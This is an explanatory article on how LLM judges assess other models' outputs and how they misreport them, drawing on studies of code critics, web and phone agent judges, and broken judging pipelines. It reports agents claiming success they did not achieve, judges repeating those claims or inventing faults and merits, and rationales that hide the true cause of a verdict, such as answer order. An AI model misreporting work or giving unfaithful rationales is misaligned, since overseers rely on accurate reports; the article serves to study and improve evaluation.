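# How LLM judges go wrong, and how they misreport the responses they assess

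## What does an LLM judge do, and where can it fail?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that assesses what another language model has written. It takes in a task and one or more responses and returns a verdict, which can be a score, a label such as "correct", or a choice between responses. Most judges also write a rationale, a short explanation of the verdict. Developers use judges because open-ended output, such as an essay or a customer-service conversation, has no answer key that a simple program could apply, and because human assessors are slow and expensive. A judge can get either the verdict or the rationale wrong while getting the other right, or it can get both wrong.

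The method got its name and its usual form in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with human preferences on two new benchmarks. MT-Bench had 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing and mathematics. Chatbot Arena was a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and voted for the better reply. It gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month. GPT-4 agreed with the human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. In June 2023 LMSYS, the organisation behind the Arena, published *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, which listed MT-Bench scores graded by GPT-4 beside the ratings from human votes.

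Zheng and colleagues named two advantages of LLM judges: they scale, and they explain their scores. The 80% figure measures only how often the judges' verdicts match human votes, so a judge can agree with a human and still describe the answers poorly.

### The common set-ups

In the simplest setup, the judge reads one response and gives it a score. For this setup, Zheng and colleagues prompt the judge to write a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. Scores put any number of systems on one scale, but they can hide small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

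In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. This makes fine differences easier to catch, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. In *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe both single-response scoring and pairwise comparison with one formula, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate responses and R is the result. With n = 1 the judge scores a single response, with n = 2 it compares a pair, and with a larger n it compares a whole list. The formats overlap in practice. For example, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) also derives preferences from single scores by checking which response scored higher.

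The third arrangement gives the judge something to check against. This may be a reference answer, as when a judge marks trivia answers with the official answer in front of it. It may also be a rubric, which Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. Many recent rubrics consist of yes/no questions, and a formula then turns the answers into a score. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) the judge gives each criterion k a mark aₖ of 1 or 0, with a rationale for each mark, and the score is the weighted average

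s = (w₁a₁ + … + w_K a_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K),

where the weights w reflect how much each criterion matters. A response that meets two out of three equally weighted criteria scores 2/3. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out the attraction: the judge no longer has to compare two outputs or keep a ten-point scale steady.

A judge in any of these arrangements may give no rationale. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) told the judges in *Judging the Judges* to reply with the single word "correct" or "incorrect". *JudgeBench* (2024) includes one judge that only names its preferred response, and another that writes its own answer to the question, then analyses both responses before deciding. A judge that gives no rationale cannot describe a response falsely, but it also leaves no reasoning to inspect when it makes a mistake.

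### What people use judges for

Benchmarks are the oldest use of LLM judges and remain a very large one. Physicians wrote 48,562 yes/no criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies that have applied LLM judges to clinical or healthcare tasks since the start of 2023.

Safety audits also use LLM judges. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, an "auditor" model puts the model under test through simulated scenarios, and a judge model then scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and according to its *Petri 2.0* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute has also adopted the tool.

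In other applications, the verdict changes what a system does next. A developer can generate several responses and keep the one the judge prefers (best-of-n). Judges also supply preference labels and rewards for training. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) links pairwise judging with collecting preferences, and single scores with tasks that need an absolute grade, such as reward modelling or feedback to students. Training on automatic rewards is straightforward when a program can check the result, such as a mathematical answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes rubrics as the standard way to extend this training to tasks that a program can't check. The model being trained then optimises for whatever the rubric and its judge reward, including what they reward by mistake.

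### The stages of a judgement

A judgement can be split into five stages: software assembles the material, then the judge reads it, describes it, weighs what it has found and issues a verdict. These stages help locate errors, but they don't describe what happens inside the model, whose verdict may depend little on the description it wrote first.

Errors can enter while the judge's input is being assembled. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, studied software that turned recorded runs of AI agents (models that act by calling software tools) into text for a judge. The software copied the agents' messages but dropped every tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps to be judged were blank. The files still matched their recorded hashes, digital fingerprints that can reveal later changes to a file but not what was missing from the start. A judge that called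 one of these steps empty would have been right about the text it received but wrong about what the agent did.

Reading failures are harder to identify. Many of the judges that Thakur and colleagues tested sometimes misjudged answers that matched the reference word for word. From a one-word verdict, we can't tell whether the judge misread the answer or read it correctly and then applied the wrong standard.

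An example from Zheng and colleagues shows how LLM judges describe and weigh responses. They took an answer about the central dogma of molecular biology (DNA makes RNA, RNA makes protein) and padded a copy of it with two rephrased list items. Both versions credited Francis Crick with coining the term, but Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave as one reason for preferring the padded version that it "mentions who coined the term". That is true, but it wrongly implies that the other version doesn't. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both noticed the rephrased items but weighed them differently. GPT-3.5 treated them as extra detail and chose the padded version, while GPT-4 treated them as redundant and chose the original.

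The last step, giving the verdict, can fail even when the earlier steps succeed. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) includes a check for rationales that argue a program is correct but are followed by a verdict of "no", and for the reverse.

### Four kinds of failure

Four failures need separate names, because each calls for a different test.

- A **misreport** is a statement about the judged material (the response or agent record under assessment) that anyone holding the same material can show to be false.
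- A **missed fault** is a real defect in the judged material that the judge does not mention.
- An **unfaithful explanation** is a rationale that does not reflect what caused the verdict, even if every statement in it is true.
- A **wrong verdict** is a score, label or choice that the task's own standard rules out.

These failures often occur together. In another of Zheng and colleagues' cases, two chatbots had to add up a bookshop bill that came to $280. One answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 listed the right amounts but added them up to $295, so it made a false statement about the total, missed the fault in the second answer and wrongly judged that answer correct. It reached $280 when it solved the problem alone.

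An invented example shows how they differ. A task requires three causes of some event, with dates, in under 50 words. Answer A gives all the dates but uses 60 words. Answer B omits one date and uses 40 words. The judge writes "A gives no dates" and prefers B.

Anyone can check whether A gives dates, whether B omits one, and how long each answer is. The judge's claim that "A gives no dates" fails that check, so it is a misreport. The judge also leaves out two faults, A's excessive length and B's missing date. Which answer reads better is a matter of taste. Whether a missing date is worse than an overlong answer is also more or less a matter of taste, because the task sets both requirements without ranking them. The verdict may therefore be defensible. A sensible person could choose B because A broke the word limit, although the judge did not give that reason.

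The judge's explanation is false, but it may still be faithful. It is faithful if the judge chose B because it misread A as undated, and unfaithful if the judge chose B because of A's length. The wording of the explanation can't show which happened, but an experimenter could cut A to 45 words, keep the dates, and see whether the verdict changes.

A rubric makes it easy to calculate how a misreport changes the score. Suppose it has three equally weighted criteria: three causes, a date for each, and fewer than 50 words. A meets the first two and B meets the first and last, so they tie at 2/3. If the judge wrongly records that A gives no dates, A drops to 1/3 and B wins.

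Small changes to the same invented case isolate each failure. The judge prefers B every time.

| Failure, on its own | What the judge writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misreport | "A has every date but is too long. B fits but lacks a date. A also names only two causes. The limit matters most, so B." | A names three causes. The remark played no part in the choice. |
| Missed fault | "A is too long and B fits, so B." | B's missing date goes unmentioned. |
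| Unfaithful explanation | "A has every date but is too long. B fits but lacks a date. The limit matters most, so B." | Each factual statement is true, but the judge would have picked whichever answer came second. |
| Wrong verdict | The same words, and length really was the reason. | The person who set the task had ruled that a missing date counts for more than extra length. |

A real example of the third row comes from Zheng and colleagues, who showed GPT-4 two answers about business etiquette in Japan, in both orders. GPT-4 preferred whichever came first, and each time it credited the winner with a wider range of topics. The topics it cited were in the answers. Only one answer covers dress code, and only the other covers titles and eye contact. GPT-4 didn't mention the order in either rationale, although the order was the only thing that had changed.

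It can be hard to tell a misreport from a missed fault. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a judge that compared two answers on the causes of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. A human reviewer preferred the same answer because the second contained historical inaccuracies. The judge's error can't be seen from the answers alone, without some knowledge of history, so it counts here as a missed fault behind a right verdict. In such cases, *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which plants errors in the wrong answers, gives no credit to a rationale that merely calls the right answer "more accurate" or that names an error other than the planted one.

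A judge's rationale can fit its verdict even when the verdict is wrong. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, annotators read the rationales behind wrong verdicts and inferred which verdict each one supported. They inferred the judge's wrong verdict in 87% of cases and the correct one in 2%, so a reader who checks only whether the rationale fits the verdict would miss most of these errors.

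### Why the report matters as well as the verdict

If people used only the verdict, a false rationale might be harmless clutter. They use the rationale too.

Auditors read what a judge writes as well as its scores. Petri summarises a model's behaviour for researchers as well as scoring it, and a false summary can mislead them about what the model did. Engineers also study what judges write in order to repair them. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examined 148 cases where a judge had wrongly flagged an automatically written database query, and sorted the judge's written complaints into recurring types. The sorting was not very reliable, as a second model that repeated it agreed only modestly with the original (a Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Other developers have a second judge check the first. In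 *OmniStepBench* (2026), the second judge compared selected positive scores and their rationales with the record of what the agent had done, and found 143 scores that the record did not support.

Chen and colleagues describe methods in which a model uses a judge's criticisms to revise its own response. In the invented example, a model that acted on the criticism "A gives no dates" would add dates that A already contains, making an answer that was already too long even longer.

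Models also learn from a judge's output. Li, Jiang and colleagues report that researchers have used GPT-4 to write rationales and verdicts for training other judges. A generative reward model is a judge that writes a rationale before its verdict and whose verdicts then train other models. It often learns from its own attempts. In the usual procedure, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the model judges the same pair of responses several times. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final choice matches the human label and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm compares that reward with the group's average and applies the resulting adjustment equally to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt, including the rationale. A blind guess between two responses is right half the time, and a false criticism followed by a lucky guess gets the same reinforcement as an accurate criticism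 followed by a sound choice. To address this, Wang and colleagues add a reward for criticisms that resemble those of human reviewers. *EnGRICH* (2026) also uses human critiques to train such models.

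## In what ways do judges misdescribe the responses they assess?

In most misreports, the judge either describes something that isn't in the response or denies something that is. The table sorts them into seven kinds, with examples based on the invented answers about the causes of an event. Answer A gives all three dates but is 60 words long, and answer B is 40 words long but omits a date. Suppose also that B only lists its causes, and that A ends with the note "(48 words)".

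| Kind of misreport | What the judge writes | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fault | "A repeats its first cause." | Three different causes |
| False claim of absence | "A gives no dates." | All three dates |
| Invented merit | "B explains how the causes are connected." | A bare list |
| Point credited to the wrong response | "B dates all three causes." | A does that, and B omits a date |
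| Misquotation | "A calls the last cause 'decisive'." | The word never appears in A |
| Wrong count or length | "B has 55 words." | 40 words |
| Self-claim repeated as fact | "A keeps to the limit with 48 words." | 60 words, and a note that says 48 |

The last row also shows a wrong count, but it is listed separately because the judge repeated an error in the response rather than miscounting.

Studies have documented four of these kinds. Researchers have counted code reviews that contain invented faults, and they have traced wrong verdicts on AI agents to invented merits, repeated self-claims and something close to false claims of absence. The other three kinds are miscounts, points credited to the wrong response, and misquotations. These have near-examples at best, and the studies of code critics, web-agent judges and phone-agent judges described below have no category for them. GPT-4 got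 the total of the bookshop bill wrong, but it wasn't counting anything in a response. Claude-v1 came close to crediting a point to the wrong response when it remarked that one answer "mentions who coined the term", although both did. The only example of misquotation is the invented one, although a program can check a quotation more easily than most other statements.

### Invented faults

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, is an early and detailed study of invented faults, in models that are now several generations old. It describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to find mistakes in Python code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT comments on passages it quotes from the code but gives no verdict.

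The tests used code with known bugs, some planted by contractors and others caught by earlier reviewers in ordinary ChatGPT output. Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written each one. On a scale from 1 (no) to 7 (yes), they rated whether a critique had at least one "fake problem", meaning an invented fault, and whether it had at least one nitpick, meaning a true complaint about something trivial. Nitpicks aren't misreports, but the paper's main comparison covers them as well as fake problems. Contractors agreed less often on these two ratings than on whether a critique had found the known bug.

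In one published sample, CriticGPT reviewed a short encryption program. It objected to the name under which the program imports a library, and to the program throwing away an authentication tag. The tag would show whether anyone had altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of CriticGPT's comments on the program is a hallucinated bug, but they don't specify which. The program does throw the tag away, so the complaint about the library is more likely to be the hallucinated one.

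Human reviewers produced the fewest fake problems and nitpicks, and ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, produced the most. CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT, but its developers described its rate as still quite high. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments produced more than humans working alone but fewer than CriticGPT. They often deleted comments and less often added them.

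Critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, partly because they made more comments. Suppose each comment has a 20% chance of naming the real bug and a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others. A critique with one comment catches the bug 20% of the time and contains a fake problem 10% of the time. With five comments, those chances are 67% and 41%, even though the individual comments are no worse. Contractors used a form to record whether a critique contained *at least one* fake problem, so the longer critique would have scored worse. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from contractors making fewer comments when they worked without a model's help.

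The researchers built this trade-off into CriticGPT. For each piece of code, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

r + λh,

where r is a score from a reward model that predicts contractors' ratings, h is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ sets how much each extra passage is worth. A larger λ favours critiques that miss less and invent more. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would help human reviewers most. The human–machine teams did better than the trade-off allowed for the model alone: for the same thoroughness, they made fewer spurious complaints.

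CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a first contractor had rated flawless. Where it reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated such answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. So the critic found real faults that people had overlooked. The other 76% of its complaints would include true but minor ones as well as invented ones.

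Comparable rates for current models are hard to find, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) deals with the same error. In its setup, one model proposes an answer, a second criticises it, and a judge reads the exchange. In every pairing of models, which included Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss models, critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they made up objections to right ones. This is some reason to doubt that newer critics typically fail by inventing faults, at least when they are free to agree.

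Invented faults do more damage when a system acts on them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) calls it "phantom refutation" when a checking model rejects a correct medical claim and the system rewrites it. The paper has a separate category for rewrites that make a correct claim wrong.

### Invented merits and borrowed claims

An LLM judge that has to decide whether an AI agent finished its task can report a success that never happened. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, collected 1,302 runs in which agents attempted tasks in a web browser, such as shopping or posting on a forum. They compared the verdicts of 12 LLM judges with experts' labels of each run as a success or a failure. Even for the best judge, about 30% of the runs it accepted as successes were failures.

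Lù and colleagues read wrong verdicts from a GPT-4o judge and described four common patterns, without giving their frequencies. One pattern, which they call missed instruction details, includes a case where the judge credited an agent with something it hadn't done. A user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found the right product, Cocoa Puffs, put it in the shopping cart and stopped. The judge wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal. The agent had told the user only that it had found the cereal, so the claim of a purchase came from the judge.

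In the pattern called misleading agent reasoning, the judge repeats a false claim made by the agent. One task required the agent to apply a search filter for a unique ID. After several failed attempts, the agent wrote that it had succeeded, although no filter was in place. The judge then reported that the agent had applied the filter.

Grounding mismatch looks similar but has a different cause. In one case, a user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge wrote that the agent had "successfully reached the correct product page". Judges without screenshots are prone to this error because they can't see the page, and the claim is hard to disprove from the agent's text alone. By the strict definition, the judge's statement is a misreport only if the material it was given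 showed which item was open. Otherwise the error came from the choice of what to give the judge.

The fourth pattern, misunderstanding action intents, leads judges to miss faults more than to misreport what happened. In one case, an agent had to find a driving time in Pittsburgh. It got the time onto the screen, then reported the task as unfeasible instead of giving the answer. The judge correctly noted that the time was visible but didn't mention that the agent had failed to give it.

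Showing judges the screen helps less than these cases might suggest. Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge different versions of the same runs and measured what share of the runs it accepted were real successes. The share was 60.7% with neither a screenshot nor a text description of the page's structure, 64.5% with the screenshot alone, and 62.1% with both.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that, on programming problems, shortcuts accounted for 92–100% of wrong acceptances in some pairings of models. A shortcut is a verdict that relies on the debate without any checking by the judge. Most often, the judge restated the claims of the model defending the answer as if that were verification. These percentages cover only wrong acceptances, so they don't measure how often a judge takes shortcuts when the answer is right.

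Judges can also go wrong by borrowing a response's approach, even when they describe the response accurately. The same paper used ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. In 89–100% of wrong acceptances, the judge adopted the proposed rule and reran the proposer's worked examples, but never tested the rule on the held-out grid. Everything the judge said about those examples could be true, but it still accepted a wrong answer because it relied on the proposer's choice of test.

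### How judges misread phone agents

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the causes of wrong verdicts. Its benchmark has 931 runs in which agents operated Android phones, each with a human verdict. The researchers tested five existing judging methods, each with both GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and studied the runs that at least four of the five methods got wrong. There were 48 such runs with GPT-5-mini and 78 with Qwen, and 22 were in both groups.

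| Cause of the wrong verdict | What goes wrong | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Successes judged as failures** | | **30** | **7** |
| Last-frame anchoring | The judge relies on the final screenshot and misses earlier evidence | 12 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar success state | The judge demands more than the benchmark does | 9 | 4 |
| Invisible state change | The change doesn't show in the screenshots | 7 | 1 |
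| Verification gap | No screenshot confirms an irreversible action | 2 | 1 |
| **Failures judged as successes** | | **18** | **71** |
| Constraint violation | The judge overlooks a condition such as "nearest" | 5 | 27 |
| Partial completion | The judge overlooks an unfinished part | 5 | 27 |
| Surface UI match | The judge takes a screen that looks right as proof | 8 | 17 |

Last-frame anchoring, in which judges rely too heavily on the final screenshot, is the error closest to a false claim that something is absent. In one run, the agent created a folder called "Agent_created", as instructed, and then navigated to another location on the phone. The judges saw that other location in the final screenshot and called the task a failure.

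Missing material can't fully explain these cases. One of the five methods shows the judge only the last screen, and another shows it the last screen with a summary of the steps. The other three supply evidence from the whole run, as screenshots or as text. A run made the list only if at least four methods failed on it, so at least two of those three failed on every listed run.

Judges can credit a response with something it didn't do because it superficially matches the request. One task asked for the cheapest one-way flight from Hong Kong to London on a given date. The agent reached a results page with the right cities and date but never identified the cheapest flight, and the judges counted the task as done.

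Most of the other causes don't require the judge to describe the response falsely. When a task said "Start chatting in message", the judges applied a different standard from the benchmark's: they required a sent message, while the benchmark required only that the agent open a new conversation. When an agent added songs to a queue and never opened the queue, the screenshots didn't show whether the task had succeeded. A judge that accepts any parking lot when the user asked for the nearest has missed a fault.

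On this reading, last-frame anchoring and surface matches are the errors most likely to be misreports. They account for 20 of the 48 GPT-5-mini cases but only 18 of the 78 Qwen cases. Overlooked conditions and unfinished parts, which are mostly missed faults, make up 54 of the Qwen cases. So the two models differ in how they fail as well as in how often. The classification seems consistent, since two raters who independently sorted 30 cases agreed on 29. But they were sorting the causes of wrong verdicts, and only for the hardest runs, rather than checking each sentence the judges wrote.

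Wang and colleagues also varied the input to a simple judge they built. Giving it 48 screenshots instead of one raised its accuracy by 2.4 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model, which is consistent with judges missing evidence from earlier in a run. In a separate test with three screenshots, adding the agent's written reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.3% to 88.9% and left Qwen's at 84.0%. Hiding an agent's account of itself might have prevented the search-filter error, but these results give no reason to think it would help overall.

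### Details lost in the judge's own notes

Some judges take notes and then decide from the notes alone, so a detail missing from the notes can't affect the verdict. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge to check whether web agents based their answers on what they had seen. The judge first turns each screenshot into notes, listing the visible words and any relevant images, icons or colours. Next it matches the notes with the claims in the agent's answer and with a list of evidence the task requires. Finally it decides whether the evidence supports the answer. The last two steps use the notes and not the screenshots.

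In one case, an agent recommended a piece of furniture and described its round tabletop and slim legs. The product photo showed both features, and a human annotator marked the answer as fully supported. The catalog left out both features, even though the instructions for the first step call for the contents of product photos. All three judge models that Nam and colleagues tested then failed to recognise the answer as supported.

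Another agent had to choose a family-friendly recreation area from its photos. The catalogs made by GPT and Gemini contained only text, so both judges concluded that the agent hadn't seen the required evidence. The agent had seen it, so this is a real example of a false claim of absence. The human annotator instead objected that the agent had claimed more than the photos showed. The third judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, accepted those claims, so none of the three gave the human's verdict.

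The blank agent steps that Xia and colleagues found came from conversion software that ran before the judge. In *EVIDENT*, the judge model itself loses the detail. Someone who compared its final explanation only with its notes would find nothing wrong.

Extracting notes from the screenshots still helped overall. Nam and colleagues tested the same judge model with and without this step on runs that humans had labelled. The judge agreed with the humans on 89–97% of runs, depending on their length, when given the extracted text, and on 58–72% when given the screenshots directly. Without notes, a judge must shrink the images from a long run or look at a few at a time, and it seems to lose more information that way than it would through gaps in notes.

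Some disagreements in *EVIDENT* don't come from a lost detail. One agent used a weather site's search results to report that Oklahoma City had no active storm warning. A human and the GPT judge accepted this, but the Qwen and Gemini judges rejected it because the agent hadn't opened the city's alerts page. Those two judges were right about what the agent did, but they disagreed with the human about whether it needed to open that page.

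### How many of a judge's statements are false?

All these studies start from wrong verdicts or from whole critiques. Measuring how often a judge's individual statements are false requires splitting its rationales into statements and checking each one, and such counts are hard to find.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, made one for models from 2023. They collected 100 human critiques and 200 LLM critiques of flawed answers to questions, reasoning problems and summarisation tasks. The LLM critics included GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna. GPT-4 split each critique into its smallest self-contained claims. Two postgraduate students marked each claim true or false, and a third reviewed their work. The precision of a critique is then

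precision = true claims / all claims.

Across all critiques, 87.61% of the human claims were true, against 71.85% of the LLM claims. The LLMs also made more claims per critique, averaging 8.10 to the humans' 3.31. Multiplying these averages by the error rates gives about 2.3 false claims per LLM critique and 0.4 per human critique.

This count helps to separate the effects of length and accuracy, which the OpenAI study did not do. If the models had kept their error rate but written only as much as the humans, they would have made about 0.9 false claims per critique, still more than twice the human figure. Length accounts for much of the gap between humans and these older models, but a larger share of the models' claims was also false. However, the models' critiques covered slightly more of what a GPT-4 reference critique mentioned, 53% against 49% for humans.

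These figures don't measure how often critics misreport responses, because the claims didn't have to be about the response. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4 an example of how to split a critique into claims, and one of those claims was "Sugar is sweet." A critic can raise its precision by adding such facts, or lower it by getting a fact about the world wrong even if it describes the response perfectly.

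Another limit is that precision gives every claim in a critique equal weight. In a worked example from the paper, a model had to fill in the missing name in a sentence saying that Kevin is more physically versatile than Nick because one of them, an injured athlete, is in bed. The model chose Kevin but contradicted itself by explaining that Nick was the one in bed. Vicuna-33B's critique called the answer correct and asked for a clearer explanation. Five of its seven claims counted as true, including the advice to be more concise and clear, so the critique earned a precision of 71% even though it had called a wrong answer correct.

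Sun and colleagues also automated the check by having GPT-4 label the claims in LLM critiques. Its labels matched the students' for about 88% of the claims. By this measure, GPT-3.5 had a precision of 80.8% and SelFee, a smaller open model, had 69.6%. GPT-4's labels are too error-prone to settle small differences between critics, but this eleven-point gap is harder to dismiss.

Later measures have moved towards comparing a judge's reasons with a human's. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) splits human rationales into separate reasons and measures what share of them the judge recovers. One change in training raised that share from 25% to 37%. The measure is good at exposing vague rationales, such as the superficial reasons OpenAI's o3-mini often gave where o3 identified specific flaws. But a judge that recovered every human reason and added several false ones would still get a full score.

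*EnGRICH* penalises additions. If the judge makes a claims, the human checklist has h items, and the matches between them add up to M, the score is

F1 = 2M / (a + h).

A judge that makes six claims and fully matches three items on a four-item checklist scores 6/10. Its three unmatched claims lower the score by the same amount whether they are false or true observations that the human didn't make, so a low score can mean either that the judge misdescribed the response or that it noticed more than the human did.

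*EVIDENT* checked a newer judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, on its claims that evidence was missing. The judge had labelled 27 runs by a Gemini agent as apparent successes that lacked some required evidence. Three people reviewed the full runs, and all three agreed that evidence was missing in 25 of the 27. The sample covers only one judge and one agent, and it can't show how often the judge failed to notice missing evidence.

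## What does a judge do when material is missing or contradicts what it believes?

A judge can make a false statement because it misread the text, or because text was missing and it wrote what it expected to find. Suppose that software cuts off the last sentence of answer B in the invented example, which names the third cause without a date. The judge sees two dated causes and writes "B dates all three causes". If it corrects itself once the sentence is restored, it had filled a gap, but if it repeats the claim, it misread. If the software had instead cut the sentence about the third cause from answer A, which dates all three, the same guess would have been right, and probably nobody would have noticed it was a guess.

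*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) tested how models from 2024 respond when material is missing. It asked each model to judge how well a response answered a query in the light of an article, but left out the query, the article or the response. A good reply would point out the gap and decline to judge. The share of replies that earned a perfect score ranged from 7% for Llama 3 70B to 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of the others assumed that the missing part was there and changed the task, for instance by judging how well the response summarised the article. GPT-4o scored the replies and was also one of the models tested, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

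Part of the trouble may be that models are bad at noticing absent text. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models struggled to identify what someone had deleted from a document, and did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. Instructions also matter. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested question-answering models, not judges, with reference material that only partly covered each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding one sentence telling them to stay within the material cut those rates to 0% and 6%. Haiku also graded the answers, which may make these figures look better than they should, but much of the gap-filling was evidently default behavior that an instruction could change.

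### Fifty-three blank steps

Xia and colleagues also told their judges to use only the text they were given. The software had dropped the agents' tool calls, leaving those steps blank, but most of the judges still gave verdicts on them.

Xia and colleagues took 30 recorded runs from a benchmark that labels each step as correct, neutral or wrong. From each run they chose two tool-calling steps, one where an error began and an earlier one that was correct. 26 of the 30 error steps and 27 of the 30 correct steps were blank. The judge was asked whether each step was an error and could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot decide". It judged each step twice, and the researchers counted a step as flagged only if it answered "yes" both times.

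The table gives the flags on blank steps when the text stopped at the step under judgement.

| Judge model | Blank error steps flagged (of 26) | Blank correct steps flagged (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 19 | 17 |

Claude Opus 5 abstained at least once on every blank step. The other four judges sometimes abstained, Sonnet 5 much more often than the rest, but they also flagged both error steps and correct ones. GPT-5.6 Luna's 20 flags on error steps aren't evidence that it detected anything, because it flagged an even larger share of the correct steps.

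A judge that flags a blank step may have imagined a tool call, or it may have counted the blank as a failure to act. The verdicts alone aren't enough to tell which happened. They also don't show that Opus is more careful in general, because it was set up differently. Opus read each step from a file, while the other judges were run later and received the text in their prompts.

When the researchers put the tool calls back, Opus's flags on the 30 error steps rose from 2 to 20. Flags on the 30 correct steps fell from 23 to 7 for Luna, from 17 to 7 for Qwen and from 15 to 9 for Terra. They rose slightly for the two Claude models, from 7 to 9 for Sonnet and from 0 to 2 for Opus.

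The missing calls also distorted the question that the pipeline was built to answer: does a judge find more errors when it can see what happened later in the run? The measure was

G = (F_E − P_E) − (F_C − P_C),

where F counts flags with the full run in view, P counts flags when the text stops at the step, and E and C stand for error steps and correct steps. With the calls missing, Opus scored (17 − 2) − (2 − 0) = 13, which looks like a strong benefit from hindsight. With the calls restored, it scored (22 − 20) − (2 − 2) = 2. Most of the apparent benefit came from steps where Opus had abstained for lack of a visible action and then flagged an error once later events gave it something to go on. The analysis had counted those abstentions as steps without an error flag.

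A similar problem occurs in robotics. In one kind of test described in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), most evaluators still reported progress when no camera view showed the task. The paper recommends that evaluators report insufficient evidence separately from a low score.

Xia and colleagues propose four requirements for the software around a judge, each with a test that needs no judge at all.

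1. Required content must survive the conversion to text. The test is to convert a message that contains only a tool call and compare the result with the original record.
2. Each checking program must cover the rules assigned to it. The test is to break every rule on purpose and see whether the program objects.
3. A failed check must stop the process. The test is to make a check fail and then try to carry on.
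4. The judge must read exactly what passed the last check. The test is to alter a file after it has passed and see whether it still reaches the judge.

The pipeline violated all four. Two separately written checking programs had approved the real files, yet both accepted a tool result that belonged to no tool call. One of them also compared a text's hash with a second hash of the same text, a check that could never fail. After the researchers added three controls, the process stopped in 18 of 19 cases with deliberate faults before a stand-in for the judge read anything. The nineteenth fault was an outdated script that never ran. The researchers tested only one pipeline, chose it because they already knew about the missing calls, and knew the code when they wrote the faults. Still, the tests take little effort, and the first would have exposed the blank steps.

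### Judging without the source

A judge can also have the whole response but lack the source, meaning the article, instruction or other material the response had to respect. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who all work at the company Hosho, varied what judges saw while keeping the judge model the same. They based their predictions on the work of W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, who argued that a regulator that senses only errors can never work perfectly. Before running the experiments, they wrote down 83 testable claims. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the threshold set in advance. Most of the theory's quantitative predictions failed, so the measurements are more useful than the theory.

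One of their examples comes from a system that answers questions from retrieved passages. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages didn't allow an estimate. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them included a price range per square foot. The reply was cautious and well written, and the judge could not have found the mistake from the reply alone.

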